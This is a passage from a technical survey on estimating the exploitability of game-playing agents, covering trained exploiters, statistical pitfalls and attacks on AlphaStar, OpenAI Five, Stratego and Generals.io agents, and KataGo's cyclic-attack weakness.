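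Other recent work tests agents in matches or in smaller games. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, extended the design of the no-limit agent AlphaHoldem but tested the result in Kuhn and Leduc poker, where exact best responses are available. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers matches against a commercial program that beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The benchmark uses a statistical method called AIVAT to remove much of the luck, which cuts the number of hands needed about tenfold. A more precise match result still doesn't measure exploitability. One of the OpenHoldem programs, built from handwritten rules, also beat Slumbot, by 57 mbb/g, although its developers consider strategies of that type easy to exploit.

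Cost is a further obstacle to using LBR on agents based on language models. *PokerSkill* (2026) evaluates such agents only in matches against GTO Wizard's program, at about 7 cents a hand with one model and 30 cents with another. LBR requires working out what the agent would do with every possible private hand. Lisý and Bowling estimate that this can multiply the computation for a hand by 1,327, even with only one bet size. At those prices, a single test hand could cost roughly $90 to $400. The cost would probably be higher, because these agents return an action without its probability, so an evaluator would have to repeat each query many times to estimate the policy.

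## Training an opponent to exploit a fixed agent

Local best response relies on a manually designed rule for valuing poker hands. A more general attack is to train an opponent to exploit the agent. This requires no special knowledge of the game, only a way to play it many times, so researchers have used it in poker, Go, chess and video games.

The evaluator first freezes the agent so that its policy no longer changes. For the exploiter, the agent is then just part of the environment. Let $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the exploiter chooses action $a$ and the agent chooses $b$. With the agent's policy $\pi$ fixed, the exploiter faces the probabilities

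$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

The fixed agent does not change during training, so the exploiter avoids the cycling that affects self-play. The best policy in this one-player problem is by definition a best response to the agent, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it. After training, the evaluator freezes the exploiter too and has it play new games against the agent in both seats. The exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

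A fixed opponent also makes the learning problem smaller. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, against exploiters that use a compact network, which the paper describes as sufficient against an opponent that doesn't adapt. In the three-player version, one exploiter plays against two copies of Solly.

### Searching with the agent's own policy

An exploiter can treat the agent as a black box and learn only from the results of its games. If the evaluator can also look up the agent's action probabilities, the exploiter can use them to plan. Timbers and colleagues built an exploiter that plans this way, combining a learned network with tree search.

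Before each action, the exploiter simulates many continuations of the game. It starts each simulation by sampling the agent's hidden information, such as its cards, from the exact probabilities given by Bayes' rule. On its own simulated turns, the exploiter favors actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. On the agent's turns, it samples an action from the agent's own policy, so the simulated replies include the mistakes this agent would make, whereas an ordinary game-playing search assumes strong replies.

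When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the game's outcome. After the search, the exploiter chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one. The network learns to predict those frequencies and the game's actual outcome.

If the agent is slow to query or returns only actions, the evaluator can train a network to imitate it and use the imitation in the search. A poor imitation weakens the attack, but the lower bound on exploitability remains valid because the final score comes from games against the real agent. The method still needs a list of possible hidden states short enough to store, which rules out some games.

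Timbers and colleagues first tested the exploiter in games where they could compute exploitability exactly. Against an opponent that chose its actions at random, the exploiter recovered between 95% and 99% of the true exploitability in Leduc, three sizes of Goofspiel and four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard. Against policies from ten iterations of CFR+, it recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% in the Goofspiel and Scotland Yard games. Against a random player in limit hold'em, it won 7,960 mbb/g over the two seats combined, out of a possible 8,800, while local best response won 5,690.

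The learned exploiter did less well in no-limit hold'em. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, it won 1,259 mbb/g when it could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Local best response, a simple poker heuristic, had won at most 763 from the original Slumbot when it could bet in every round, but 4,020 when it had to check or call in the first two. If the reconstruction is faithful, the learned exploiter won less than a third of what the heuristic had. A high recovery rate in small games therefore doesn't guarantee one in large games.

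### When the exploiter keeps losing

Timbers and colleagues also attacked agents they had trained with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero simulates possible continuations before each move, and more simulations make it stronger. When their exploiter trained directly against two Go agents that ran 800 simulations per move, it won roughly 20% of games against one and 40% against the other.

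An exploiter's failure to win isn't evidence that an agent is sound. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes an action more likely when it leads to a better result than expected. If the exploiter loses every game, its network soon predicts a loss in every position, so no action does better than expected and the exploiter has nothing to learn from. If its early play would win one game in a million, it has only about a 10% chance of winning even once in 100,000 training games. An agent with a serious flaw that takes a long plan to reach would therefore get the same result in this test as a perfect agent.

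One remedy is to start with an easier opponent. Timbers and colleagues also trained the exploiter against a Go agent that used one simulation per move, then continued from the same weights against versions using 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. The exploiter's win rate rose to around 90%, so the direct attack alone would have badly underestimated the agent's weakness.

The win rates from the direct attack were also too low to count as exploits. An attacker can always use a copy of the agent, which in a two-player zero-sum game breaks even on average over the two seats. An exploiter that wins 20% or 40% of its games does worse than the copy, so its result doesn't show that the agent's exploitability is above zero. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a 90% win rate shows that exploitability is at least 0.8.

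The difference between 20% and 40% is better evidence that the first agent was harder to learn against with that method and budget than that it was less exploitable. Timbers and colleagues take it as a sign of lower exploitability. The first agent was also the weaker player, winning only 23% of its games against the other.

Starting the exploiter from a copy of the agent's weights is another way to get early wins. The copy already plays well, but it may share the agent's weaknesses and take a long time to try the odd-looking moves that would expose them. An exploiter trained from scratch doesn't inherit the agent's move preferences, but it first has to learn the game. Neither start is always better, so a thorough evaluation would try both.

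### Choosing among several exploiters

Training runs with different random seeds can produce very different exploiters, so evaluators usually train several and keep the best. Varying the algorithm also helps. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains agents for games with up to thousands of players, attacks each policy with three exploiters. Two use different policy gradient methods, and the third looks one step ahead with a learned estimate of each action's value. The paper uses the largest average over 1,000 evaluation games as its estimate of what one player could gain by deviating alone.

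Picking the largest average introduces a bias. Let $J_k$ be the true average winnings of exploiter $k$ and $\hat J_k$ its average in the evaluation games. Each $\hat J_k$ is right on average, but the largest of them tends to belong to an exploiter that was lucky:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \hat J_k\Big]\;\ge\;\max_k J_k$$

Suppose ten exploiters each play 100 games against an agent, winning or losing 1 per game, and all break even in expectation. Each exploiter's average result has a standard error of 0.1, and the best of the ten averages is expected to be about 1.54 standard errors above zero. An evaluator who uses the best average would typically report an exploitability of about 0.15, even though none of the exploiters can beat the agent. This figure is not a reliable lower bound on exploitability, because it can exceed what a perfect opponent would win.

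The solution is to choose the best-scoring exploiter using one set of games, then measure it on a new set. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new average is an unbiased estimate of what the chosen exploiter wins. Playing more games in the first set also reduces the bias in that set's average.

Holeček and Lisý took the second approach in their tests of *NashDreamer*, which adds a learned model of the game to an existing training method. Against each trained agent they ran ten PPO exploiters per seat for 3,000 updates, evaluated each over 100,000 games, took the highest average in each seat and added the two. If the result of one game has a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of ten adds at most about 0.005 per seat. The differences between the best exploiter and the average one are much larger:

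| Method | Goofspiel, best | Goofspiel, mean | Battleship, best | Battleship, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| MMD with a learned model | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| R-NaD with replayed games | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| R-NaD with a learned model | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

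These are estimates of NashConv after 30,000 batches of training, averaged over ten agents per method. In Battleship, the average exploiter's estimate was roughly a fifth to a quarter lower than that of the best of ten exploiters. For R-NaD with a learned model in Goofspiel, it was 45% lower. An evaluator who trained only one exploiter per seat would usually report an estimate close to the average exploiter's.

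Holeček and Lisý also used the reasoning behind the copy test to check for failed attacks, in which an exploiter wins less than the agent's own policy wins in the same seat. None of the estimates based on the best exploiter failed this check. Of the estimates based on the mean, only the 0.093 in Goofspiel failed, because of two of its ten agents. An exploiter that passes may still be far from a best response.

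They warn against comparing these estimates with exact NashConv values or with estimates from any other budget. Training the exploiter for longer can raise the estimate even when the agent hasn't changed. If one paper reports 0.3 after 3,000 updates and another reports 0.5 after 30,000, the second agent may well be less exploitable. Even at equal budgets, an agent can look less exploitable because it is harder to learn against.

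In Goofspiel, exploiters won less than half as much from NashDreamer, which adds a learned model to R-NaD, as from R-NaD alone. Holeček and Lisý would have missed this main difference if they had only played the two kinds of agent against each other, because they saw no difference in win rates in those matches.

### Exploiters against population-trained video game agents

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to league training and PSRO in Street Fighter II. Both sides played the character Ryu, and the agents saw only the screen image. For each training method, they froze the highest-rated agent for each side and trained a PPO exploiter against each one until the exploiter's results stopped improving.

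| Training method | Training steps, millions (left / right) | Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against the built-in opponent | not given | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale PPO | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
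| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

"Left" and "right" are the sides the frozen agents played on. Independent PPO trains the two sides against each other directly, and the two-timescale version lets one side learn faster than the other. The win rates are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 5 percentage points.

Based on the difference in Elo ratings, the league's left-hand agent should beat the right-hand agent from independent PPO in about 95% of games. The league had also used about 14 times as many training steps. Even so, opponents trained to exploit each agent beat the league agent in 94% of games and the PPO agent in 91%.

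Every exploiter won more than half its games, so the agents were indeed exploitable. Li and colleagues note that population training helped a little compared with training only against the built-in opponent. They also had people play against the agents. The agents defended themselves when attacked, but people could beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moments.

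This is strong evidence about these agents but weaker evidence about league training in general. AlphaStar's league trained almost 900 players, while the Street Fighter league had one main agent and three exploiters on each side. The researchers tested only one game with one character and gave the agents no human games to learn from.

An earlier set of experiments shows that an exploiter's failure can be hard to interpret. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) used five two-player Atari games and a simple volleyball game, cutting each game off at 300 steps. They proposed Nash DQN, which estimates the value of every pair of actions the two players could take at once, treats the estimates as a small matrix game and plays its equilibrium. In a variant, the agent also trains against an exploiter.

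After training, they attacked each agent with new exploiters that learned from scratch for 10,000 games. The games are symmetric, so a score above zero means that the exploiter found a weakness:

| Game | Self-play | NFSP | PSRO | Nash DQN | Nash DQN with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 68.89 | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
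| Tennis | 4.35 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The exploiters' large positive scores show that self-play and PSRO left serious weaknesses. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner. This worked against opponents that never learned to reach it, but an exploiter that did learn won heavily. Adding an exploiter to Nash DQN's training didn't help, since new exploiters scored higher against that variant than against plain Nash DQN in five of the six games.

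The negative scores are much weaker evidence about exploitability. A copy of the Nash DQN agent would average zero against it in Boxing, so an exploiter that averages −74.57 hasn't learned to play as well as the agent itself. Ding and colleagues addressed this by training some of the exploiters for 50,000 games, as many as the agents had used. The Nash DQN agents remained hard to exploit in four of the five retested games, all except Double Dunk. That makes the result more convincing, though a better attacker might still succeed.

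They also tried the exploiter on two small random games with known equilibria. It averaged 0.26 and 0.04 against the exact equilibrium policies, while a best response would have earned 0.29 and 0.13. Every evaluation could include a test like this, which shows how far an exploiter falls short of a best response in a game with a known solution.

Two selection effects bias the reported scores. For each attack, Ding and colleagues smoothed the exploiter's results over neighboring games and took the highest point on the curve. If each point averaged 50 games with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 200 independent points would be about 0.4 too high by chance. They also show only the best-performing agent from each method's five training runs, which makes the methods look less exploitable than they typically are. These effects work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect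 them to cancel. The differences in Boxing are too large for selection to explain, but differences of a few tenths in Surround or Slime Volleyball may not be real.

### The cost of finding an exploit

In some games, exploitability can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. Go has no draws under common rules, so one of the two seats wins with perfect play. If an agent always makes the same move in the same position, a best response always beats it in the losing seat. In the winning seat, the agent either beats every possible opponent or loses every time to a best response that plays a sequence of moves that defeats it. NashConv can therefore only be 0 or 2, and exploitability only 0 or 1. A beginner's program and a superhuman program with a single flaw both have an exploitability of 1. Chess adds only one more possible value, because a game can also end in a draw.

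Such agents differ in how hard it is to find the winning sequence. The same distinction can matter even in games of chance. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds, which has an exact exploitability of 1, with a policy from seven iterations of CFR+, which has an exact exploitability of 1.01. Their exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ policy.

An evaluator can measure how much training an exploiter needs, in games or computation, before its win rate passes a chosen level. In Street Fighter, where exploiters eventually beat almost everything, this measure might have separated the agents better than the final win rates did. The amount of training that any one attack needs is an upper limit on the minimum required, since a better method might need less. An exploiter that succeeds after little training is therefore strong evidence that an agent is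 easy to exploit, but needing a lot of training is only weak evidence that the agent is robust.

The total training used for an attack should include failed runs. If one exploiter in ten succeeds, an attacker without prior knowledge should expect to train about ten. Holeček and Lisý trained ten exploiters for each of two seats, each on 192,000 games, a tenth as many as the agent had trained on. Attacking one agent therefore took twice as many training games as producing it. In each experiment, the search-based exploiter of Timbers and colleagues used roughly 128 of Google's AI chips to play games and four more to train the network.

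Evaluators can also test whether an exploit survives small changes to the agent by adding some randomness to its choice of moves or changing how much it searches, then playing again. If an agent never varies its moves, an exploiter can memorize one winning game, and a thousand evaluation games may all be that same game. The agent is still fully exploitable by definition, but a little randomness could make that exploit useless.

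### What to report

A reader can judge an exploiter's result only with the following information:

- **The agent:** which version the evaluator froze, how much it searched before each move and whether it chose moves at random.
- **Access:** whether the exploiter could use the agent's action probabilities, only its actions, or only the results of games.
- **Method:** the learning algorithm, starting weights, rewards, permitted actions and any sequence of easier opponents.
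- **Budget:** the number of exploiters, including failures, and the games and computation each one used, next to the amount that went into training the agent.
- **Score:** the chosen exploiter's average over fresh games in each seat, with a margin of error, the units, and a statement of whether the total is NashConv or half of it.
- **Baseline:** what a copy of the agent would score in the same seats.
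- **Calibration:** how much the same exploiter recovers from agents with known exploitability, preferably in a similar game.
- **Progress:** the learning curve, including when the exploiter first broke even and whether its score was still rising when training stopped.

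## What opponents found in StarCraft, Dota, Stratego and Generals.io

StarCraft, Dota, Stratego and Generals.io are far too large for anyone to compute a best response to an agent, so evidence about exploitability comes from whoever attacked these agents: exploiters inside the training process, strangers on a public ladder, crowds invited to try to exploit the agent, or a later agent from the same developer. These attackers differed widely in their access to the agent, the number of games they played and their reasons to look for a weakness.

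### AlphaStar's exploiters

The AlphaStar league had one main agent for each of StarCraft II's three races. It also had three main exploiters to attack the main agents and six league exploiters to attack the whole league.

Each main exploiter started from a network trained to imitate human games. It joined the league as a frozen opponent once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion training steps if it never did. It then started over from the imitation network. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The main agents also improved against held-out agents trained to follow 17 chosen strategies, such as attacking early with flying units.

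The exploiters' results may also have declined because each new exploiter had the same short time to beat a stronger opponent. At the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second, 4 billion steps take about 22 hours, while the main agents trained for 44 days without a reset. Exploiters could therefore do worse even if the main agents had as many weaknesses as before. Training also penalized agents for departing from the imitation network's choices, which made exploits unlike human play harder to find.

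Later work suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters missed weaknesses, since the goal-directed exploiters in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* were much better at finding them. The agent trained with these exploiters won more than half its games against top human players in repeated play, which gives people time to adapt.

Vinyals and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on one map, with one race and 10 billion training steps. They compared ways of choosing training opponents by the agent's Elo rating and by its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

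| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best method, but on average some past version beat it in more than half of their games. Mixing in past opponents during training fixed this particular weakness without reducing the agent's strength. However, past versions are a weak test of worst-case performance, because the agents in the other three rows had trained against them.

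A second experiment compared whole leagues and found that adding exploiters made a league much harder for other leagues to beat. Each league played the mixture of its members that was hardest for the other to exploit, and the score was the expected result between the two mixtures. A league of main agents alone scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised this to 35%, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 62%. Vinyals and colleagues describe the score as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only strategies that one of the leagues had discovered.

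### AlphaStar against people

AlphaStar played people on Battle.net, StarCraft II's matchmaking system. The final version won 61 of 90 games (25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 as each of Terran and Zerg) and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment and played for ordinary rating points, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so they could not reliably tell when they were facing it. The researchers stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games because the account's anonymity had been compromised.

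Under these conditions, nobody outside the project could play one version repeatedly to look for a flaw. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. The 29 losses aren't evidence of a common flaw either, since strong players can beat a sound agent in some games.

There are two hints of weaknesses in AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent. A preliminary version beat the professional player MaNa in all five games of a series, but a prototype restricted to a human-like camera view then lost to him. Because the agent had changed, the loss doesn't show that MaNa had learned to exploit it. Another professional, TLO, who worked on the project, said the final agent didn't always notice everything when he did several things at once.

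### OpenAI's one-against-one bot

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built a Dota 2 bot for games with one hero on each side. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that over three days at The International, the game's annual championship, the newest version available won all 18 of its games against the professionals Arteezy, Sumail and Dendi. Sumail called the bot unbeatable after losing 6–0, but he then won two of three games against the previous day's version.

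OpenAI also let people at the event play the bot and try to beat it by any means possible. They played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

- **Creep pulling:** A player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers, into chasing them as soon as they appeared. With dozens of creeps following the player around the map, the bot eventually lost its tower.
- **An early speed advantage:** Two cheap items made the player's hero much faster than the bot's at the start, which allowed a quick first kill. The player then had to use that lead to kill the bot once more.
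- **An early burst of attacks:** Several strong players killed the bot at the first level by landing three to five area attacks in quick succession. This took a lot of skill.

The first two exploits relied on unusual situations more than on better play. The professionals' 18 losses had given no sign of them.

Earlier that week, the professional Pajkatt had won one of three games by buying a magic wand earlier than any opponent the bot had faced in training. OpenAI added this item choice to the training games and expected similar changes to fix the exploits from the public event. OpenAI was in effect adding best responses to the training population by hand. Each addition addresses a known exploit but does not show how many others remain.

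### OpenAI Five in public

OpenAI opened Five, its five-hero Dota system, to the public for 78 hours in April 2019, just after it had beaten the world champions. OpenAI (2019) announced the event, called Arena, as a way to find out how exploitable Five was. Anyone could register a team and play as often as they liked. Results went to a public leaderboard, and players traded ideas on Reddit and Discord. In a blog post about the championship match, Irpan (2019) expected someone to find a gimmick that worked, and pointed out that any professional team able to beat Five consistently would get a lot of free publicity.

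Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, and that 29 of those teams won a total of 42 games. Five therefore won 99.4% of all games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the human side abandoned, usually because it was losing. The average team played only 2.3 games, so the overall win rate mostly reflects teams that had little time to learn.

The teams that won at least once did much better, winning 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team accounted for ten of the 42 wins, which ONE Esports describes as a streak achieved with one consistent strategy. If all 29 winning teams had been evenly matched with Five and had each played ten games, the chance of any team winning all ten would have been about 3%. The streak is therefore good evidence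 that this team had found an exploit.

The press figures aren't fully reliable, though. Engadget also reports that three other teams each won three games in a row. Adding the ten-win team's victories and one win for each of the remaining 25 teams gives at least 44 wins, but Five lost only 42 games.

The winning strategy avoided fights between the full teams. According to ONE Esports, the players attacked along one of the map's three lanes and killed Five's creeps before they reached the human team's base, which kept the buildings there hard to damage. The players used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings. Once Five's main building was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose, and Five was slow to defend it.

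Berner and colleagues had seen a related weakness earlier in training, when OpenAI Five favored large group fights and fell behind if the other team avoided them. The final version gathered resources better when behind, but it still relied heavily on group fights.

Some of Five's weaknesses came from hand-written rules that controlled what items the heroes bought and how they used the courier that delivers them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said after Arena that these scripted parts were a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change, but that the heroes could still learn to deal with invisibility. Arena also used a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes.

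OpenAI itself trained an even stronger opponent. To check its training method, it trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of Five's computation. Five had won 99.4% of its games against the public, but Rerun beat its final version in over 98% of games. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the games were split evenly between the two sides of the map, Five's exploitability is at least 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Rerun wasn't trained to exploit Five and won because it was a better player.

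### Two Stratego agents

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepMind's DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), was the first agent to reach human expert level. It learned through self-play with regularized Nash dynamics and used no search during training. DeepMind tested it against other Stratego programs and against expert players on the online games platform Gravon. The human players could look for weaknesses only by playing against it.

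*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a successor, Ataraxos, which trains by self-play with magnetic mirror descent and searches before each move. Training begins with strong regularization and large updates, then lowers both, which should reduce the bias that a fixed regularization penalty causes. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes Ataraxos's play as superhuman.

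Neither the theory nor a direct match would show which of the two agents is less exploitable. Regularized Nash dynamics has the stronger guarantee, but it was harder to exploit in only one of the two games where Holeček and Lisý trained exploiters against both methods.

One possible weakness in Ataraxos is that its search relies on a separate network to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. That network is trained on Ataraxos's self-play games, so its estimates might be wrong when an opponent arranges or moves pieces in ways that never come up in self-play. Li and colleagues saw something similar in small games, where adding a component that inferred hidden information made programs more exploitable. It is not known whether this happens in Stratego, but training an exploiter could help answer the question.

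Cost is less of an obstacle than it once was, because the whole system took only a few thousand dollars to train. The full agent searches before every move, so each game against it takes more compute, but an exploiter could start by playing against the network alone and move on to the full agent later.

### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

Generals.io is a strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general. Each player can see only the area around their own territory. Straka and colleagues trained an agent for it in seven days on four GPUs. The agent learned only from wins and losses against its current version, without a population of opponents or any human games.

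An earlier Generals.io agent, zero v3, was trained with extra rewards for gaining army and land and with a population of three models. Its developers, two of whom also worked on the new agent, found that self-play without those rewards produced an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy. The new agent used neither the extra rewards nor a population, and it won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, losing the other because of a connection failure. It also used more computation and a different network, however, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the population.

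The new agent's final network averages the parameters from roughly the last thousand training iterations, which takes little compute. Straka and colleagues suspect that this averaging preserves responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. After the early part of training, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. This figure comes from matches between the two, so it doesn't show whether averaging also lowers exploitability.

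From April to June 2026, one fixed version played 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts on the public ladder and won 946 of them. It was first in all ten weekly standings. Matchmaking chose the opponents, who played for rating points. They could study public recordings of every game but couldn't inspect the network. The table shows the four opponents with the highest win rates among those who played at least ten games, followed by the two who played most often:

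| Opponent | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KyIe VaIentine | 21 | 43% |
| shimatetsu | 42 | 40% |
| I Got Smoke | 10 | 40% |
| 0dd | 31 | 29% |
| Mithraaaa | 249 | 26% |
| Kongbai | 130 | 14% |

None of these opponents broke even, so the ladder results give no lower bound on exploitability above zero. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, has the most informative record. After 249 games, Mithraaaa was still losing about three in four, and won only two of seven more over the following months. Players with only 10 or 21 games are much weaker evidence, since one of them could have a winning strategy and still be behind by chance.

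The agent also lost 40 of 346 games against people rated below 80, while the top players were rated above 100. These losses aren't necessarily mistakes, because with hidden generals and simultaneous moves, even an equilibrium policy will sometimes guess wrong and lose to a weak player. An exploit would be an opponent or strategy that wins more than half its games against the agent over a long series.

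Straka and colleagues evaluate their agent using ladder records and matches, not by training an exploiter against a fixed version of it. That test would take little compute, because training the agent took only 672 GPU-hours, and an exploiter given a tenth of that would need less than three days on one GPU. The training code and a fast simulator are public, so an outside group could also train a similar agent and attack it.

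### What a win rate implies about the worst case

A win rate over many people is an average, while exploitability depends on the best possible opponent. If $v_i$ is what opponent $i$ wins per game on average over both seats, and $n$ opponents play equally often, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\;\le\;\max_i v_i\;\le\;\text{exploitability}$$

In Arena, the average was about −0.99 per game, while Rerun later averaged at least 0.96 against the same agent. The two numbers are compatible because the formula allows the average to be far below the maximum.

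A high win rate limits how common successful opponents can be. If an agent loses a fraction $L$ of its games, opponents who beat it in at least a fraction $w$ of theirs play at most $L/w$ of all the games. OpenAI Five lost 0.58% of its Arena games, so teams that won at least half the time played no more than 1.2% of those games. This may be the more useful fact for a developer whose agent will meet ordinary players, but it doesn't limit how often a rare successful team can win.

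The number of opponents also matters. Suppose a fraction $q$ of players would find an exploit if they faced the agent. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent opponents finds it is $1-(1-q)^n$:

| Test | Opponents | If 1 in 100 would find it | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, final version | at most 90 | 60% | 9% | 1% |
| Generals.io ladder | 173 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
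| OpenAI Five Arena | 3,193 | over 99% | 96% | 27% |

Arena could thus detect exploits that the other two tests would probably miss. The calculation is approximate, because players learn from one another and some have several accounts. It also leaves out strategies that no person would find in a few games. Each exploiter that Holeček and Lisý trained played 192,000 games, about 26 times as many as all the Arena teams combined.

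Incentives may also explain some of the difference in results. A ladder player who spends 50 games on strange experiments loses rating points, while visitors to OpenAI's public events had little to lose and came to beat the bot. Those events produced the clearest human exploits in this section. The agents and games also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that incentives caused the difference, but it is a reason to give less weight to a ladder record that shows no exploits than to a failed public attempt to break the same agent.

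## What opponents found in superhuman Go programs

The most thorough published attacks on a superhuman agent come from Go. Their main target was KataGo. Because it is open source, the attackers could play a frozen copy as often as they liked and look up its network's output in any position, which AlphaStar's ladder opponents could not do. KataGo learned by self-play, not in a league, so its failures are not direct evidence about population training, although one attempt to repair it comes close.

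### Training an exploiter for KataGo

KataGo works much like AlphaZero. A network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Without search, KataGo's best network in 2022 played about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

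In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained exploiters against that network. Like the AlphaZero exploiter of Timbers and colleagues, theirs used the target's network to predict its replies and trained against gradually harder versions of the target. The exploiter started from random weights and lost almost every early game. It could still learn from these losses because its network was also trained to predict things other than the winner, such as who would own each point on the board.

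Training the first exploiter took only 20 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by leaving stray stones in KataGo's territory and waiting for KataGo to pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that contained stray stones. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A second exploiter, trained against the patched program, found a much more serious weakness.

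### The cyclic attack

In Go, neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by occupying every empty point next to it. The exploiter starts with a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring, and the exploiter then surrounds the ring.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points left around it. An amateur would see this and do it, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the exploiter fills the last empty point next to the ring and removes this huge group from the board. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

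The exploiter loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo only because of a specific flaw. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later put it at 10%, using a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. With the exploiter fixed at 600 visits per move, Wang and colleagues found:

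| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the games were split evenly between the colors, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.95 at 4,096 visits and about 0.44 at ten million. The second figure comes from only 50 games, so the win rate behind it could be off by 12 percentage points. KataGo still lost more games than it won with about 2,400 times as much search, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Giving the exploiter more than 600 visits didn't help it, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on looking far ahead.

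### Other programs and human attackers

The exploiter also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. These win rates are low, but the exploiter planned its moves around KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently.

People adapted better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then used the attack without computer help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones (extra stones placed before the game begins), an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of game records, lists five programs besides KataGo that lose to cyclic attacks: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and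 FineArt.

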